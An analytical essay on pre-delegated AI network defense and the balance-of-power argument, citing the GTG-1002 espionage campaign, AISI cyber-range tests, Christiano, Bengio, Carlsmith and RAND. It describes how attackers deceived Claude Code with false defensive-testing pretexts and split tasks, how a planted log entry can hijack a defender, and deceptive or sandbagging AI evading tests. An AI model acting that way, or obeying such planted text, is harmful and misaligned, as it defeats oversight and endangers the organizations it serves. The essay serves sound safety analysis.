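# Whether handing defense to adaptive AI agents in advance brings back the alignment problem

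## What it means to give an AI defender authority in advance

In pre-delegated defense, people authorize a system before an attack to act during it without asking them. Most organizations already do this in small ways. Antivirus software quarantines a file, or a mail server blocks a sender, because an administrator authorized it to do so months earlier. A defender might also have broader authority to lock staff accounts, rewrite the code of a running service or disconnect a whole site from the internet. If it does any of these wrongly, it harms the organization as an attacker would.

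People are now considering larger grants of authority because attackers use AI agents that carry out most of an intrusion on their own, and a defense that waits for a person may come too late. Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that many AI systems, most of them on our side, will keep any rogue system in check. This is known as the balance-of-power argument. For that to work, the systems on our side would have to act fast, and act well in situations that no rule covers.

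Much depends on what sort of system receives the authority. There are roughly four:

- A fixed rule is a response that someone wrote in advance as "if this happens, do that", for example "after ten wrong passwords, lock the account", and that a person can read and check.
- A search-and-test program generates many candidate inputs or repairs for a piece of software, runs them, and keeps the ones that pass its tests.
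- A policy trained by reinforcement learning maps what the network's sensors report to an action, and gets that mapping from a long series of simulated attacks in which good outcomes earned it a reward.
- A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, which takes in logs and instructions as text and issues commands.

The last two are adaptive defenders. They choose a response by learned judgment, so nobody can work out from written rules what they will do in a new situation. Search-and-test programs fall in between because a person can read the procedure and the tests, but nobody can predict which repair the search will find.

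### Alignment, hijacking and plain mistakes

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations they did not foresee. For example, an AI defender might respond to an intruder in a company's network by switching off the alarm sensor on the server he is using instead of removing him. This could be an alignment failure, or a different problem that people easily mistake for one.

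The company may have given the defender the wrong objective. If its engineers gave the defender a higher score in training for fewer alarms per day, switching off a sensor would improve its score.

Developers may instead score the defender correctly, by intruders removed, and still end up with a system that pursues something else. In every training exercise, the alarms stopped once the intruder was gone, so a defender that had learned to stop alarms earned the same score as one that had learned to remove intruders. The two would behave differently only on a real network where the defender could switch off the sensor. The objective has generalized wrongly in this case, and rereading the scoring rule would not have revealed the problem because the rule was correct.

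Deliberate deception is harder to detect by testing. A deceptive system has an aim its makers would reject, and it behaves well in tests because they would retrain or withdraw it if it didn't. It then switches off the sensor on a night when nobody can step in. Good test results are weak evidence against deception, since a deceptive system would produce them too.

A defender with sound goals can still be hijacked. The intruder writes a fake IT notice into a log file, claiming that the sensor is faulty and needs to be switched off, and the defender reads the log and complies. The defender can also make an ordinary error, with no bad goal or trick involved, if it mistakes the sensor for the intruder's program and shuts it down, as a tired analyst might.

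The record of that night could look the same in all five cases, yet a fix for one does little for the others. For example, filtering what the defender reads helps against hijacking but does not correct a wrong objective. Real incidents are ambiguous in the same way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) mentions several cases across the sector in which agents under test took actions their operators had not intended. One was the July 2026 intrusion into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The actions alone do not show which cause was responsible.

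### An espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent

The best-documented AI-run intrusion campaign so far dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. This is the company's own account, and it names no victims.

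The operators got the model to cooperate by telling it that they worked for security firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. A similar story could mislead a defender built on a similar model, so the case is relevant to hijacking as well as speed.

The attackers did not give their agent full authority. People approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials on sensitive systems, and the final choice of what to take. In one example sequence, Anthropic reports one to four hours of work for the agent and two to ten minutes for the human. In another, where the agent extracted data from a database, the figures are two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. So the attackers faced a version of the defender's choice and kept human approval at key steps, which took little time. They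 had reason to do so, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including credentials that did not work, and the operators had to validate its claims.

### One intrusion, minute by minute

The timeline below follows a single intrusion through a public-facing application to show how much an approval delays the defender. Such applications are one of four routes through which 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began, according to figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The other three are phishing, misuse of valid accounts and exploitation of remote services. The attacker moves at the fast end of the GTG-1002 figures, taking one hour to get in and look around, two hours for the database, and two minutes and five minutes for his own approvals.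 The spacing of the steps within those stages and all of the defender's times are assumptions, and anyone with real incident logs should replace the defender's times with their own.

| Minute | Attacker's agent | Automatic response | Analyst on shift approves | Engineer on call approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts scanning a web application | | | |
| 45 | Has a working exploit; its operator takes two minutes to approve | | | |
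| 62 | Is inside and has listed the internal services | | | |
| 65 | Logs in to the customer database with a stolen password | | | |
| 70 | Maps the tables | Alert | Alert | Alert; a pager goes off at home |
| 71 | | Cuts off the database server | | |
| 80 | Still mapping | | Opens the alert | |
| 96 | Still mapping | | Cuts off the server, with its owner's consent | |
| 120 | Creates a hidden account for later use | | | |
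| 165 | Finishes copying the data | | | |
| 190 | Has sorted the data; its operator has chosen what to keep | | | Cuts off the server |

The automatic response and the analyst on shift both save the data, but the engineer at home loses it and also has to find a hidden account.

Some notation makes it easier to see what delegation buys. Let $D$ be the time from the first suspicious act (here the database login) to the damage, $a$ the time until the alert, $h$ the time a person takes to approve, and $e$ the time to carry the response out. The speed gap is the difference between the time the attack needs to do its damage and the time a human-approved response needs to stop it:

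$$D - (a + h + e).$$

When this is negative, the person is too late. In the table $D$ is 100 minutes, $a$ is 5 and $e$ is 1. For the analyst $h$ is 25, so the difference is 69 minutes to spare; for the engineer on call $h$ is 119, and the difference is minus 25. Pre-delegation removes $h$ and nothing else. It therefore changes the outcome only when

$$a + e < D < a + h + e,$$

which for the analyst on shift means attacks that take between 6 and 31 minutes. If the attacker worked ten times faster, $D$ would be 10 minutes, and only the automatic response would save the data. If he worked a hundred times faster, $D$ would be one minute, the alert would come after the theft, and authority given in advance would be worth nothing without quicker detection.

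At the pace of GTG-1002, then, hiring a night shift closes the gap as well as an autonomous defender does, and nobody has to trust a machine's judgment. The case for delegation gets stronger as the number of alerts grows. If twenty alerts arrive together and one analyst needs 25 minutes for each, the last one isn't resolved for more than eight hours. This is a realistic worry. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), Canada's cyber agency reports that attackers increasingly use tools that link several stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets, and the government's information office adds that AI leaves organizations "less time to respond".

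The table also leaves out nights with no intruder. An automatic defender that cuts off the database at every alert also does so for false alarms, and disconnection is disruptive. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October 2026 and shut down several applications, most of which were running again by 19 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack* (2026). Czechia took its citizen portal and electronic ID service offline after an attack later that month. People made those decisions, presumably after weighing what the public would lose. An AI defender with the same authority would have to weigh that itself in the minute after the alert.

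### What AI attackers can do by December 2026

GTG-1002 used a model from 2025. The best public measurements of newer models come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for attack exercises. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that people need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first completion, in April 2026, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

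AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The new Mythos version also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The post estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months up to February 2026, and both of these models are above that trend. The estimate rests on few long tasks (six that take eight hours or more), and it measures length by how long a task takes a human. A model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily faster, so the doubling time should not be used in the formula as the rate at which $D$ shrinks.

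AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest test, on a network with stronger security controls than the earlier range and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429.

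Constantin adds that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

These attacks are slow compared with the timeline. Five hours gives an analyst who has noticed something ample time to respond. But the published times don't directly measure $D$, because they run from the start of the attempt rather than from the first suspicious act. Much of the models' work was also research, in which they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. An attacker who already has the technique could plausibly repeat it elsewhere in much less time, though the test did not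 measure this.

The test also did not measure the race between attacker and defender. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks what it detects as malicious. This was a modest defender with authority given in advance, and it did not prevent any of the 23 takeovers. Zero Energy had no security team or AI system responding to incidents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a routing mistake let the models reach protected internal services from the start. A real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" whoever is watching, according to AISI, as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technical chief, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that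 a model could evade a capable security operations team. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Haigh also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some British company networks as they stand, and he expects freely downloadable models to become comparably capable during 2027, Help Net Security reports. Most of his advice concerns measures slower than minute-by-minute defense: reducing exposure to the internet, making repairs within hours instead of days, and rehearsing plans for isolation and recovery. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The count shows that such attacks are becoming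 more common, but it doesn't measure how many minutes defenders have to respond to each one.

### What approval was for

The person who approves a response often has to decide more than whether an alert is real. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute, in which participants played senior officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, and they said that having a detailed response plan ready before the crisis was a priority. These are opinions from a game, and a plan does not by itself give a defender authority to act. But the disagreement is relevant because a defender that acts at minute 71 has no better information about who the attacker is than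 the officials do.

Human approval also lets a person block a harmful action without knowing why the system proposed it. If the defender proposes to switch off a sensor during an attack, an alert analyst will refuse, whether the cause is a wrong objective, an objective that generalized badly, deception, a planted log entry or a mistake. This check is imperfect (the GTG-1002 operators had to verify their agent's reports before relying on them), but it covers all five causes. Without it, whoever authorizes the defender to act without review needs separate grounds for confidence that it will be safe from each cause, and needs them before the attack.

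## Where the balance-of-power argument assumes aligned defenders

The balance-of-power argument seems to offer a way around that requirement. If many AI systems guard us, perhaps we don't have to be sure of any one of them, because the rest would deal with a defender that went wrong as they would with any other rogue system. The argument then depends heavily on why we should expect the rest to behave, and its proponents give quite different reasons.

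### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument bluntly in an interview with TIME in early 2024. Asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI, he answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take down a badly behaved one, as police and armies do. He included systems that are bad through poor design as well as those made bad on purpose. He also wants strong AI in many hands, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else.

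LeCun expects the defending AI systems to be good because people set their goals. Building in a drive to dominate would be stupid and useless, he told TIME, since nobody would buy the result. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans have access to powerful weapons too. His reply addresses the worry about who is armed, but the comparison with police has another weakness. Societies trust their police partly because courts and elected governments can discipline them, and some societies have good reason not to trust theirs.

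Other writers rely less on the defenders being good. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hopes for checks and balances among AI systems, with developers using some systems to look for faults and dangerous behavior in others. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wants rivalry. People restrain the powerful by setting them against each other in courts, markets and elections, and he thinks AI systems with separate identities and something to gain from exposing one another could work the same way. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes getting work out of many capable systems with different training and different tasks, some making plans and others criticizing them, so that a harmful plan gets through only if a good number of systems collude. (Whether they would collude is a dispute of its own, and it turns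 on how alike the systems are.)

The remaining proposals concern the resources available to defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes developing protective technology faster than harmful technology, against threats ranging from pandemics to authoritarian government. He calls this program "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's narrower proposal, in *AI for AI safety*, is to use AI systems to reduce the danger from other AI systems. They could secure the world's software, watch for rogue activity, detect attempts at manipulation and speed up the development of diagnostics and vaccines. Ordinary AI systems competing in the economy would also leave less money and influence for a rogue one to gain, although Carlsmith doubts that focusing on this would do the most good.

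Much of Carlsmith's list is work that people could do months before an attack and check at leisure, whereas LeCun's police have to act during the attack. The two proposals therefore require different amounts of trust, even though both involve AI defending us against AI.

### The premises

Written out as steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Some AI systems will try to do serious harm, because someone built them for it or because their design went wrong.
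2. Many more AI systems will belong to people who want to prevent that harm.
3. Those systems will together be able to find the harmful ones and stop them in time, which in a fast attack means acting without asking anyone.
4. They will use this ability as the people responsible for them intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw. (This is the premise that assumes alignment.)
5. Too few of them will fail or change sides at once to cancel their advantage.
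6. No attack is so much easier to carry out than to prevent that a single success does irreparable damage.
7. So the defenders will keep the harmful systems in check.

Readers can easily miss the step from premise 2, which is about owners, to premise 4, which is about what their machines do. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, makes this his first objection to the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He answers that nobody can be sure the goodwill of an AI's owner guarantees that the AI will behave well.

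LeCun's answer that we set the agents' goals addresses this gap only partly at best. Bengio points out that engineers design only how a system learns, and that what it learns is too complex and opaque for them to rule out unseen intentions. In the alarm-sensor case, setting the goal at best prevents a wrong objective, but a correct objective could still generalize wrongly.

Bengio's second argument is about AI in general, but it applies especially to defenders. It concerns a system that is given a main goal $G$ and an approximate description $S$ of what it must not do. This works as long as the system can easily achieve $G$ without violating any interpretation of $S$. When the two are hard to achieve together, the system has to optimize, and it tends to find readings of $S$ that nobody meant, much as lawyers do for a client who wants to keep profits up while staying within the letter of the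 law. For a hospital's network defender, $G$ might be to expel intruders and $S$ to avoid interrupting care. These rarely conflict until there is an attack, when they conflict constantly, and a competent attacker would try to make them conflict. A defender with pre-delegated authority therefore faces the hard case while nobody is reviewing its choices.

Bengio's other objection is to premise 6. A minority of rogue systems could choose the kind of attack that most favors whoever strikes first. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop quietly and release everywhere at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. States rarely use such weapons because the disease may spread back to their own people, but an AI trying to get rid of humans would not have that reason for restraint. Even a majority of perfectly aligned defenders could lose this way, so solving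 alignment would not be enough to make the argument work.

Bengio claims only that nobody can be sure of premises 4 and 6, and he still thinks we should try to find countermeasures. His objections put the burden of proof on anyone who offers the balance of power as a reason not to worry, but they don't show that good AI would lose.

### What strategy-stealing would give us

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives a more careful reason than the comparison with police for why having more systems or more resources should decide the outcome. Christiano takes the name from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player can't have a winning strategy. If he had one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy himself, and both would win, which is impossible.

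Applied to AI, the argument starts with an unaligned AI that controls 1 percent of the world's resources while people control the other 99 percent. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people as a whole should keep about 99 percent. This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The assumption requires only that a comparable strategy exist and be within the group's reach, so people don't have to watch the AI and imitate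 it.

The strategy-stealing assumption has conditions, mainly alignment. A group can match the AI only if it has its own AI that is about as capable and works for the group. Christiano regards the difficulty of alignment as the most salient way for the assumption to fail. The assumption gives a reason to think that people with aligned AI could keep what they have without being first or strongest everywhere, but it can't replace premise 4. People must also use their resources to protect what they have, and Christiano worries that some will hand theirs to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

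The balance-of-power argument also assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. War often doesn't work that way. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, a rogue AI holds 1 of them, and it finds a way to destroy half of everything. If it did so, the AI would lose half a unit and people would lose 49.5. People might sensibly give it 20 units to refrain, which would leave it with 21 without a fight. People could make the same threat against the AI, but carrying it out would destroy 49.5 units of their own and only half a unit of the AI's.

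People also have bodies to protect. Suppose the AI has one unit and can release a pathogen with a one in ten chance of killing everyone and leaving it with all 100 units. If the pathogen fails, people shut the AI down and it loses its unit. Releasing the pathogen is worth 10 units on average to the AI, ten times what it has. Every human group could release the same pathogen, but doing so would be worth nothing to any of them, so they have no comparable strategy, however good their own AI is.

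Another difficulty is that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will presumably respect his mistakes too, a handicap that an unaligned rival doesn't have. Christiano's answer is that the wishes to respect are broad ones. He means an owner who wants the AI to acquire influence that he can use as he likes, and who wants to stay in control of it, rather than one who tells it to start a car company because he hears those are profitable. For a network defender, the equivalent would be "keep this network in our hands" instead of "block this address". This removes the handicap, but the broader the instruction, the more the result depends on the system's idea of what its owner would want in a case he never thought about, which is premise 4 again.

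The strategy-stealing argument is also about the long run, in which a group that falls behind has time to catch up. A company that loses its database in 100 minutes doesn't have that time.

### If the defenders must be fully aligned

Critics sometimes call the balance-of-power argument circular. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, make a related charge against plans to use AI systems to solve alignment step by step. They say these plans make an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can safely use the AIs meant to deliver it, and somewhere in the story the problem "gets implicitly solved". Applied to the balance-of-power argument, the charge would be that the argument assumes alignment is already fully solved and therefore proves nothing.

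An argument is circular when the only reason for accepting one of its premises is the conclusion itself. A conditional argument establishes that the conclusion follows if a certain premise is true, but whether the premise is true is a separate question. For example, "If the bridge holds, the truck will get across" is useful to someone who inspects the bridge. The reasoning becomes circular only if the driver's reason for thinking the bridge will hold is that the truck will get across.

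By this test LeCun's version isn't circular, because he gives an independent reason for premise 4, namely that people set the goals. That reason may be poor, but that is a different fault. The argument's usefulness also depends on which worry it is meant to answer. It is a reasonable reply to "what if a criminal builds a harmful AI?", since the criminal's intentions are no evidence about anybody else's system. But it does very little to answer "what if we don't know how to make AI do what we intend?", because the defenders would be built with the same ignorance. LeCun's remark about AI that is bad "either by bad design or deliberately" doesn't separate the two worries. If competent engineers can produce a bad system by accident, so can the people who build the police.

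A related argument really is circular. Suppose a company gives defender A broad authority because defender B will stop it if it misbehaves, and trusts B because A will stop it. Each system's good conduct then depends on the other's, and nothing outside the pair keeps either in check. Adding a hundred more systems only makes the circle longer. The arrangement needs an outside check, such as a person who can switch the systems off, a test that doesn't depend on their cooperation, or a reward scheme like Brin's. Rewarding systems for informing on each other works even if nobody trusts them, as it sometimes does among thieves, provided that the systems want the rewards and people control them.

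The charge that the argument proves nothing holds only if no defender short of a fully aligned one is both useful and safe to use. Even then, the conditional would still show that alignment doesn't have to succeed in every laboratory, because the laboratories where it succeeded could contain the failures of the others, as long as premises 3, 5 and 6 also held. That should reassure anyone who thought a single careless developer would be enough to doom everyone, but it isn't a reason to stop working on alignment.

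### If they only have to be reliable enough

The balance-of-power argument may need only that enough defenders be reliable enough at defense, not that every AI be aligned. A system that cancels stolen passwords has to cancel the right ones, leave everything else alone, and keep doing so when someone is trying to fool it, but it doesn't have to share anyone's values about politics or the distant future. Karnofsky, Brin and Drexler can all be read this way, since the arrangements they propose would be pointless if every system were already trustworthy.

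How many defenders must work properly depends on the attack. Suppose a hundred organizations each have their own defender, and 95 of the defenders work properly. An attacker who steals customer records one organization at a time can harm only the other five organizations. But if all hundred store the design of the same pathogen, the attacker needs only one copy and can take it from any of those five. The kind of failure also matters. A defender that does nothing leaves its organization unprotected, but one that misuses its authority is itself an attacker, and it already has access. The argument therefore needs separate assurance that enough defenders work and that very few misuse their authority. A good record of catching intruders is evidence of the first but only weak evidence of the second.

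Carlsmith thinks the weaker demand might be met if there is a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can greatly improve our defenses but can't disempower humanity, given the restrictions people place on them. Inside that range, safety comes mainly from limiting what the systems can do, so their motives matter less. He doesn't claim that the range exists, since systems capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. Even if it does exist, developers may pass through it too fast to get much from it, or people may fail to get useful work out of the systems.

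The first of these possibilities underlies an objection that Carlsmith takes seriously and calls "dangerous rogue options". The objection is that AIs capable and powerful enough to help meaningfully could also disempower us, so we would need substantial alignment before we could use them safely. This is a better version of the circularity charge because it is based on a need for substantial alignment rather than a complete solution, and it includes the reason for that need. Past the sweet spot, people rely on the systems to choose not to take over, which Carlsmith considers much scarier.

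He is writing about whole civilizations and frontier models, but his two variables, ability and permitted options, also apply to a single company's defender. Giving a defender more authority can take it out of the safe range even if its intelligence doesn't change. If it can only isolate one server for ten minutes, after which the server reconnects unless a person objects, its motives hardly matter because the worst it can do is tolerable. They matter a great deal if the company lets the same model isolate any server indefinitely and alter the logs.

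The weaker demand can rescue the balance-of-power argument only with evidence about how particular defenders, with particular powers, behave under attack. The number of friendly systems isn't evidence of this kind. Carlsmith's own list of difficulties includes the possibility that power-seeking systems will deliberately do worse on safety work than on other work, and weak evaluation would make that harder to catch. Evidence from tests also has to account for that possibility.

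### Hunter/killer AI

The weaker demand is hardest to meet when the opponent is itself an adaptive AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Michael Vermeer (2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He asks what the United States could do by itself at short notice. His three options are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and the use of AI tools to fight the rogue system.

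Vermeer uses the term "hunter/killer AI" for a tool that would spread to the machines running the rogue AI and remove it. He lists three requirements. The tool must have advanced offensive cyber skills to establish itself on new systems. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptive opponent with substantial computing resources. And it must stay under human control or be effectively aligned with humans. He thinks it reasonable to assume that people could provide the offensive skills, since the rogue AI presumably already has them.

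Vermeer is much less sure that one system can both beat the rogue AI and stay under control. He writes that the two may be "mutually exclusive", because a hunter without its opponent's independence and agency probably could not compete. Developers could pair the hunter with a guardrail AI, a second system that restrains it, but that restraint might make it lose. Vermeer introduces these tools as narrow models with their agency removed or restricted, but it is hard to see how a hunter/killer could do what he describes and still fit that definition.

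Another tool in the same paper, "digital vermin," has a smaller version of the problem. These would be self-copying programs that starve the rogue AI of computing power by competing for it. Ideally they would contain a kill switch, so that people could get rid of them once the crisis was over. But the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them, so Vermeer treats this means of control as optional.

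Vermeer's dilemma is a conjecture, and he gives a reason it might not hold. In his scenario, the rogue AI has to break into scattered devices and fight their defenses to get computing power, whereas its hunters could have whole data centers. He thinks this advantage might make up for the hunters' constraints, assuming that capability depends in practice on the available computing power.

A rough calculation shows what the counterweight requires. Let $C_d$ be the defender's computing power and $C_r$ the rogue's. Suppose that effectiveness grows as the power $\alpha$ of computing power, and that controls leave the defender with a fraction $k$ of the effectiveness it would otherwise have. The defender comes out ahead when

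$$k\,C_d^{\alpha} > C_r^{\alpha}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{C_d}{C_r} > k^{-1/\alpha}.$$

If the controls remove nine-tenths of the defender's effectiveness ($k = 0.1$) and effectiveness grows in proportion to computing power ($\alpha = 1$), ten times the attacker's computing power is enough to make up the loss. If effectiveness grows only with the square root of computing power ($\alpha = 0.5$), the defender needs more than a hundred times as much. Nobody knows the right values for such a contest, and one formula can't fully describe it. But either ratio is imaginable between a government with data centers and a program running on stolen machines.

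Computing power doesn't compensate for every kind of control, though. If a person must approve each step, the delay $h$ is the same however many chips the defender has. Extra computing power also doesn't help if the rogue AI isn't a fugitive, for instance because it is running inside the data center of the company that built it. And if the defender itself went wrong, it would still have the data centers behind it. A surplus of computing power reduces the disadvantage of constraining a defender, but it doesn't show whether the constraints hold.

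Vermeer thinks the AI tools look relatively more likely to work than his other options, but those options are weak. The tools remain highly speculative, and he warns that the tool might itself become "a secondary problem". He concludes that it is imperative never to face such a crisis. His dilemma doesn't carry over to ordinary network defense, where the opponent is usually a criminal group with a rented model and the defender doesn't have to chase anyone across the internet. It applies more strongly the closer the opponent comes to an AI that adapts, spreads and can't be reasoned with or arrested.

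### If narrow tools are enough

If the defenders can be narrow tools with no goals of their own to worry about, relying on them isn't circular and poses little dilemma. But this view requires showing that narrow tools can stop a capable, general attacker. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post, denies that they can. It argues that aligned AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against if it is to protect us indefinitely without itself damaging humanity's prospects. It would follow that weak AI can't defend us against strong AI.

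The post relies mostly on analogies. Terrorists and the security services both need people who can shoot and who can spot a weak point. Hackers and security professionals need the same knowledge of how computers work, and people move between the two groups. More generally, attacker and defender both have to understand the terrain and search it for vulnerabilities. Even in a lopsided conflict, such as an occupying army against guerrillas, individual fights are between two groups of soldiers, and both need to fight well. The post includes a warning that its thesis is not well argued and may be too strong as stated.

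It also contains the best counterexample. An attacker has to show that a vulnerability exists, while a defender has to show that there is none. The defender can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, to rule out whole categories of flaws without finding each one or knowing what any particular attack would look like. This takes very different skills from hacking. A proof stays valid when the attacker gets smarter, as long as the specification covers what he tries.

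Vermeer and Heitzenrater give a more general reason for hope in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They argue that even a superintelligence would have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It can't send commands through an unplugged cable. But real systems seldom operate at those limits, and an attacker may persuade a technician to plug the cable back in.

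Narrow defenses would be very valuable if they worked. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defenses able to stop a superintelligence that tries to do harm would also work against an obedient one controlled by a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Alignment alone offers no protection against such owners, since an AI that does what its owner intends would help them. This gives us reason to hope that narrow defenses work, but it doesn't show that they do.

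Even if the symmetry thesis is right about what defenders must be able to do, it leaves open how much they may do without human approval. A model with all of an attacker's skills can look for flaws in a copy of the network and write repairs for people to examine, without any authority over the real network. Drexler's proposal suggests that the required skills needn't all be in one system either. Bengio's alternative similarly separates ability from agency. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), he argues that frontier development is on a dangerously shaky path and proposes "Scientist AI", powerful systems that developers would build around honesty and uncertainty. Such a system could tell an analyst what an intruder is probably doing without pursuing any particular outcome.

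Someone still has to act on the advice, and the analyst takes 25 minutes. The case for giving a capable defender authority in advance needs a further premise, that some attacks will get past the proofs, the repairs and the fixed rules, and will then do their damage faster than a person can respond. If such attacks exist, a system has to meet them with its own judgment, and premise 4 has to be true of that system. Otherwise, people can use very capable AI in defense without giving it that authority.

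## Deciding whether the threat requires a defender that learns

A NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 argued in detail that such attacks will come and that defenders must be able to learn in order to meet them. The group considered a military vehicle, ship or drone with enemy malware already on its computers. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) explain that the enemy may be jamming the radio, or the crew may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection, which would prevent a remote security team from watching or responding. The crew, if there is one, probably has neither the skills nor the time to deal with the malware. Software on board therefore has to find and fight it alone.

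Here the approval time $h$ from the timeline above has no upper limit, and a night shift wouldn't shorten it. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018) extends the argument to infrastructure that must almost never fail and that people can't reach or defend quickly enough.

Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, make a separate argument for learning. They expect enemies to use malware that finds its own targets inside a system and devises its attacks on the spot. Because such malware would evolve rapidly, they conclude that the defending agents must learn too. They didn't expect these agents to be in daily military use for at least 10 to 15 years, but the attackers have arrived sooner. The models that took over AISI's hardened test network in 2026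 formed hypotheses and built their own tools along the way.

So the premise combines two claims, that the defender must act without a person and that it must use learned judgment to choose its response. A jammed radio supports only the first claim, since a fixed rule also works without a radio. The second depends on how much people can write down beforehand about what the malware might do and how to respond.

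### The NATO group's agent

The group's reference architecture is a general plan of the parts that every such agent should have, so that agents from different countries can work together. It has these functions:

- Sensing collects data from the device, the network and the agent itself.
- World state identification compares the data with stored patterns and decides whether something is wrong, for example because two onboard systems that never communicate have started to.
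- Planning works out possible responses as a tree. One function lists the actions available in the current state, and another predicts what each would lead to. In the group's example, a vehicle in combat has an altered system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. It can do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. The agent predicts that shutting down the radio may be followed by a weapon malfunction.
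- Action selection compares the predicted outcomes with the agent's goals, such as keeping information intact, protecting the crew and completing the mission. Their relative importance may change during the mission. In an emergency, the agent takes one of the first plans it has.
- Action execution carries out the plan with a system administrator's privileges, and checks both whether each step worked and what else it changed.
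- Collaboration and negotiation lets the agent exchange information with other agents, and with human commanders when it can reach them.
- Learning uses the results to improve all the other functions.

The agent also stores a model of its world, that world's current state and history, knowledge of how it changes, and the agent's goals. Théron and Kott describe the goals as the rules that define the mission and the limits of the agent's actions.

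People could write much of this as readable rules. Kott and colleagues allow either rules or trained neural networks for both planning functions. Alignment matters most in action selection and learning. When selecting an action, the agent may have to weigh the crew against the mission in a situation nobody described. Learning can change how the agent weighs them.

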